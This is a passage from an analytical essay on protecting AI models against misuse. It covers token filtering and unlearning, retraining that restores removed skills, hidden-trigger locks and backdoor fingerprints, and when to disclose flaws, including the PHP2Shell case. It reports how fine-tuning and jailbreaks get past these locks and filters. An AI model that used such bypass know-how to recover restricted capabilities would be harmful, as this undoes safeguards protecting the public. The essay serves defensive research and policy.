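Filtering whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to stop models with up to 1.8 billion weights from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. A document-filtered model matched an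 unfiltered one trained with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

They also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Models trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much as models that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. However, for larger models, an attacker needed less fine-tuning relative to the original training.

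In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. During the main training, they also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical research articles each model then had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Protection | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
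|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Every protection failed after retraining on a very small amount of text. With filtering alone, the larger model took about a hundred thousand tokens to retrain, roughly the length of a novel. Suppression, the best method, raised that to about twenty novels' worth.

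This looks much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word of medical articles. A model can probably improve at prediction by learning the articles' vocabulary and style, well before it knows much medicine. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a far broader subject than the one removed in *Deep Ignorance*.

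The advantage of token filtering over unlearning also shrank, from 13 times in Rathi and Radford's largest model to about one and a half times here. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model they had already filtered, which gave unlearning a head start. In all the studies, protection during the main training lasted longer than protection added afterwards, but there is no reliable figure yet for how much longer.

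### Kimi K3.1 Pro

All these models are small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced the model in October 2026 and published its weights the next month. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

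Moonshot deliberately tried to limit its new model's hacking ability, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. This reduced the model's gain over its predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, cancelling only about a sixth of the improvement.

Hacking may be an especially hard skill to filter out. A model that is good at writing, testing and repairing software already has most of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at those things. Knowledge of a particular virus is easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from the rest of software work. K3.1 Pro may also be weak evidence about filtering data from the start of training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained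 version of Kimi K3. If so, it was built on a model that had already learned from its own training data.

Moonshot could have kept the higher score and tied the model's hacking skills to a secret phrase, but that wouldn't obviously have worked better. The skills would still have been in the public weights, available to anyone who could retrain or steer the model. A model this large is expensive to run and even more expensive to retrain, which would keep out casual attackers for a while, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

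### Whether outside scrutiny is worth the loss

Supporters of open release say outsiders can find flaws only in models they can examine. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and less concentrated power among the benefits. The *International AI Safety Report*, which they quote, adds that open weights let researchers around the world work on a component most of them could never afford to build. Research on hidden triggers supports the argument for outside access, since Li and Kim's retests, Microsoft's scanner and Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiments all depended on open-weight models. A hospital can also check a downloaded model for backdoors the developer never mentioned, which it can't do with a model it uses through a website.

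Opponents of release can reply that most of this research didn't need anyone to release a protected product, because the researchers planted backdoors in ordinary public models themselves. A company could have its method reviewed in the same way and keep its own model private. Open design also usually relies on outsiders finding flaws and the owner repairing them, but once the weights are public, a repair never reaches the copies that attackers keep.

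Both arguments are sound, but which one matters more depends on what the safeguard protects. If it protects dosing details found in any pharmacology textbook, losing it does little harm and the scrutiny is probably worth more. If it protects knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, finding a flaw after release is too late. The safeguard also achieves little if people can download an equally capable model without one.

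The hidden trigger should matter little in deciding whether to release the weights, because these safeguards, apart from the fingerprint, offer little protection after release. The owner loses more by giving up the ability to watch how people use the model, filter its replies and cut off someone who misuses it. A developer can also do some of the scrutiny before release by giving its own testers the weights without the trigger and seeing whether fine-tuning restores the restricted ability. If it does, the lock won't hold in public. A failed attempt is encouraging but not conclusive, because a different attack might have worked better, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own tests.

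## What to disclose, to whom and when

Suppose a tester finds that a short training run makes the pharmacy's assistant give its restricted answers to anyone. The tester could publish the method immediately or tell only the pharmacy chain. Computer security researchers have argued about this choice since the late 1980s. The practices they settled on are a reasonable starting point for hidden triggers, but they mostly suit flaws that somebody can fix.

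### How disclosure in stages became normal

Full disclosure means publishing everything about an attack immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after a delay. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money or perks for people who report flaws.

Hall and colleagues trace how these disclosure practices developed. Early researchers shared flaws through email lists and online magazines such as Bugtraq, and some companies responded to their reports with hostility. The encryption company RSA instead offered prizes to people who found weaknesses in its systems. Many organisations now have a team that receives reports, and security conferences regularly accept papers devoted entirely to breaking something, which was once controversial.

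Security researchers still disagree about how long a finder should wait before publishing a flaw, but they widely believe that the finder should tell the owner privately first and the public eventually. The private stage gives the owner a head start on attackers, and the prospect of publication pushes the owner to use it. A bounty makes reporting more attractive, but it doesn't settle when to publish. If a company pays finders to keep quiet forever, its customers may be no safer.

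### Attacks after full disclosure

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared attacks on flaws that finders had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws they had first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for known kinds of attack.

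After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, which suggests that attackers may choose to attack when defenders are busy. But the total number of attacks was about the same for both kinds of disclosure.

The total stayed the same because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In a post for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers explain that attackers abandon an attack when it stops working. They infer that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, and they warn against concluding from their results that limited disclosure is better.

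That inference is plausible, but alerts record only attacks, so they can't show whether people repaired their machines. Attackers could also have lost interest for other reasons, and the flaws that people publish at once may differ from the ones they report quietly. The damage also depends on when the attacks happen. If 60 percent of machines are unprotected in the first week and 20 percent two months later, 1,000 early attacks will succeed about 600 times and 1,000 late ones about 200 times. Full disclosure does less harm overall only if it gets enough people to repair their machines sooner.

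One repair protects every user of a model that runs on its owner's servers. A downloaded model has no equivalent of the countermeasures that cut attacks short in this study, so publishing a flaw in its lock would probably still make attacks start sooner without ending them.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers repaired two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Their planned coordinated disclosure went well for ten weeks but failed in the last two days.

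The maintainers had known about part of the problem for much longer. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it. Each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

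On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, 12 days into a new audit, reported a working attack with the same underlying cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported a further way to attack it on 24 August. The repair then became the Foundation's top priority. It changed 390 files, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*.

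This is good evidence that a flaw can go unrepaired while only insiders know about it, but weaker evidence for full disclosure, because the maintainers sped up their work before anyone had published anything. They did so because outsiders had shown that the flaw was dangerous and that several teams could find it.

The maintainers planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October, but the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online that Tuesday. In TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, describes people everywhere immediately hunting for the flaws and trying to build attacks. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published the fix more than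 six hours early, so attackers could study the repaired version while everyone else was still waiting for it.

The leak also misled defenders. According to Daubois, the most often repeated stopgap was a setting that helped only with the other, less serious flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the official advisory's first recommendation for the more serious flaw. A partial leak can therefore help attackers more than defenders, because a hint about where to look is enough for attackers but doesn't tell defenders exactly what to change.

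Secrecy may have failed before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, so somebody had either heard about them early or found them independently.

The damage was smaller than many people feared. Two days after the release, Jones (2026) reported in *PHP exploitation moves at slower-than-expected pace, but millions remain at risk* that there was automated attack activity but no wave of successful break-ins. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted mass hacks. Governments and companies had taken websites offline, including more than 30 British government services, while they installed the fix. Their speed may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than the warnings implied. In December,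 Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

### Why AI shortens the useful delay

A private report protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. As an illustration, suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance each month of finding it independently. Over a three-month delay, the chance of this happening is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

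If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, it becomes

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

The real rates are unknown, but several teams found the PHP problem within weeks of each other after it had gone unexploited for years. Gibler's account also shows that a rumour of a flaw helps attackers more than it used to. It was of limited help when the search took an expert months, but when a tool can search quickly, knowing that the search is worth running may be most of what an attacker needs.

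AI also takes up defenders' time. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. If attackers prefer busy periods, as Mitra and Ransbotham suspect, a large number of reports makes it riskier to publish a flaw before its fix is ready.

Coordinated disclosure is still useful, because defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. But these considerations favour shorter delays and sharing the secret with fewer people. Having correct advice ready to publish as soon as something leaks would also help.

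### Closing the source code

Some organisations have responded to AI by hiding their source code. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its code in April 2026 after doing so for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason and said the company had to put customers' data first given AI-driven threats. Cal.com kept an open version for hobbyists.

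NHS England, which runs the health service in England, made a similar decision two weeks later. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that staff had to make all source code private by default from 11 May. HSJ, a health policy journal, understood that NHS England acted after researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model told the organisation that the model could find flaws in open-source software the NHS used. One researcher who found such flaws told HSJ that restricting access "will not improve security". Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push* quotes a spokesperson who described the restriction as temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of new AI models.

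Critics thought the decision came too late to help. The blog post *nhs goes to war against open source* (2026) argues that others had already copied the code, that Mythos had probably seen it in training, and that AI tools can examine a program without its source. In *Open by Default After AI*, Kimmich and John (2026) object that NHS England published no threat model, meaning an account of which attackers it had in mind and what they could do.

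On 14 May, British officials published the guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They accept that source code helps attackers a little, by reducing uncertainty and speeding up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But they consider the weaknesses themselves and slow repair much more important, so they tell departments to keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception has to write down who the attackers are, what they would gain from publication, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception should be narrow and time-limited.

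NHS England did not change course. Six months later, Näder (2026) found in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the public code collections at four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from view since May. Näder works for a group that campaigns for free software, but anyone can check the count by seeing which pages have gone.

Open code has problems too. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the security company ControlPlane found passwords, other credentials and other flaws in the British government's public code. Official guidance already forbids putting secrets in code, whether public or private, but teams evidently still do it. Publishing a design is therefore safe only if somebody checks that it doesn't contain the key. A company that published the training files for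 a hidden trigger would also reveal the secret, because the examples contain the trigger phrase.

The officials' advice seems sounder than NHS England's policy, at least for code that has been public for years. Cal.com has a somewhat better case for keeping its new code private, since attackers won't have copies of it, but fewer people will be looking for flaws.

### Five decisions about a hidden trigger

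A provider with a hidden-trigger safeguard has to decide about at least five kinds of information, though both sides of the source code dispute tend to treat openness as a single choice. The British test for exceptions works quite well on each kind. The last column of this table gives the default that seems most defensible.

| Information | Who needs it | What an attacker gains | When to disclose it |
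|---|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists, and what it does | Users, companies that build on the model, auditors, regulators and the public | A reason to start searching | When the model launches |
| The method | Auditors and researchers, with an outline for regulators | A better-aimed search or bypass | At launch, without the trigger |
| Test results | Buyers, auditors and regulators, with a summary for the public | A guide to which attacks work | A summary at launch, with details for auditors |
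| The trigger | The owner's software or authorised users, and occasionally an auditor | The restricted content, or a start on removing the safeguard | Not while it is in use |
| Known failures | The owner, then customers and other developers with the same design, then the public | A working attack, until somebody repairs the flaw | In stages, ending in publication |

The PHP rumour is a reason to worry about announcing that a safeguard exists, though such an announcement gives attackers less information than the rumour did. Attackers learned from the rumour that a particular program had a serious unrepaired flaw, whereas a notice that a model has a secret phrase reveals only that a safeguard exists. Entrants in the Jane Street contest knew that all three large models had backdoors, and nobody fully worked out two of them. If a safeguard stops working once people know it exists, the owner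 should replace it, because a former employee could easily reveal its existence.

The most useful document to publish about the method is a threat model. Hall and colleagues want it to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can tell from it whether the design covers that threat, which takes more than listing a few exclusions. They admit that this will take time. The pharmacy chain's version could state that its lock is meant to stop customers who use the website, but not jailbreaks or anyone who has the weights. Attackers would learn little from this, since they would try both anyway. A hospital thinking of downloading the model would learn that it shouldn't rely on the lock.

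Test results are harder to divide between public and private. SudoLM's medical lock almost never leaked on direct requests, but a jailbreak got past it nearly half the time. Publishing only the rate for direct requests would badly mislead customers, while publishing the jailbreak rate with the exact prompts would show attackers how to get past the lock. A company could publish both rates, name the general type of attack, and give the prompts to auditors who need to repeat the test. The rates should also come from the model that customers use, since an ordinary update can undo a lock.

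Auditors rarely need the trigger itself. They can test a demonstration model with a throwaway phrase, or send questions through a server that adds the real phrase without showing it. Fingerprints are an exception, because the owner eventually has to prove to somebody that the phrase was fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues suggested registering it with a trusted third party. An owner could also publish a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the phrase and a long random number:

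commitment = H(trigger ‖ random number)

Here H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Years later, the owner can show a judge the phrase and the random number, and the judge can check that they produce the published code. The random number is necessary because without it a computer could try all 100 million two-word phrases and find the one that matched. A commitment proves when the owner chose the phrase, but not whose model it was trained into.

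### Reporting a failure

How long a finder should wait before publishing a failure depends on how quickly the owner can repair it. If the phrase "copper heron" leaks and the chain runs the model itself, the chain can train in a new phrase within minutes and test it within days, so a delay of several months would protect nobody. Once it has tested the new phrase, the chain could publish what happened, including how the old one leaked, so that other owners could check for the same weakness.

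If the failure is a jailbreak that gets past the lock without the phrase, a new phrase won't help. The chain may need a new filter or a different design, which could take weeks. Other companies that use the design need a private warning in the meantime. The PHP case suggests keeping that group small, since one recipient's early release exposed everyone else.

When the weights are public, waiting for a repair makes little sense, and honest users need to know that the lock has failed so they can stop relying on it. The finder could announce the failure soon but withhold the method, at least where the restricted knowledge is dangerous. This would hold off unskilled attackers for a while, but skilled ones would take the announcement as a hint, as people did with the PHP rumour, so the method probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

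Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of Swire's model supports the same conclusion. In that model, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. All three conditions apply to people who have downloaded an AI model.

### What laboratories and laws hold back

AI companies already divide information about their safeguards in roughly this way. In early 2025, Anthropic published the method behind its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and reported how often they blocked attacks. It had also run a bug bounty on a prototype, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months looking for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None found one. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a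 week, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. The two versions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the public test found weaknesses worth knowing about.

Companies can disclose more to government testers than to the public. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had shared versions of its models without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and information about known weaknesses with the American and British institutes that evaluate AI models. The testers found new weaknesses, which the company then addressed. This is close to coordinated disclosure, except that the testers start with much more information than an outside finder would have. The arrangement's weak point is the testers' independence. If a company chooses its testers and can veto what they publish, the public learns about failures only when the company agrees.

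California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to publish certain safety documents but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

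Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI give regulators at the EU's AI Office fuller documents than they give the public. They publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and can omit sensitive commercial information and details that would make a safeguard less effective.

A developer could keep a trigger out of its public documents under either set of rules. It would be harder to justify hiding the trigger's existence on security grounds, though the developer might try to call that a trade secret. Both sets of rules deal with severe risks from the most advanced models, so they wouldn't require the pharmacy chain to mention its lock and probably wouldn't require a large developer to mention a fingerprint.

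### A user's claim to know

Telling users about a safeguard can improve security, because they can then report its failures and avoid relying on it too much. Users may also have a claim to know that a model has hidden behaviour, even if telling them makes nobody safer. Hall and colleagues note that people who buy AI products should be able to understand what a company is promising them, and that people whose lives these systems affect want assurances about those effects.

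The two arguments support different disclosures. If security were the only concern, the pharmacy chain could tell a competent auditor about its lock without telling customers, because the auditor is far more likely to find a flaw. But that wouldn't help a customer decide whether to trust the assistant. The customer's claim to know is also narrower, because a customer needs to know that the assistant gives some people fuller answers but doesn't need the phrase or the training recipe.

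The strength of a user's claim to be told about a trigger depends on how the trigger affects them. A fingerprint that never affects ordinary answers gives users little to complain about, although a company that builds on the model might still want to know about it. A fine-tuning customer has a stronger claim. The model that Li and Kim trained with BackdoorAlign got worse at mathematics. An honest customer who saw such a drop would want to know that the provider's extra training examples might have contributed to it.

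Locks raise the most serious conflict. A lock like SudoLM's is meant to make the model seem as if it never learned the restricted material. A patient who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller and gets a vague answer might conclude that there is no particular limit. If the assistant instead replied that it couldn't give dosing details here but a pharmacist could, the patient would know to ask one. The same reply would tip off an attacker that the assistant might have something to unlock, but that does little harm if the phrase is hard to guess.
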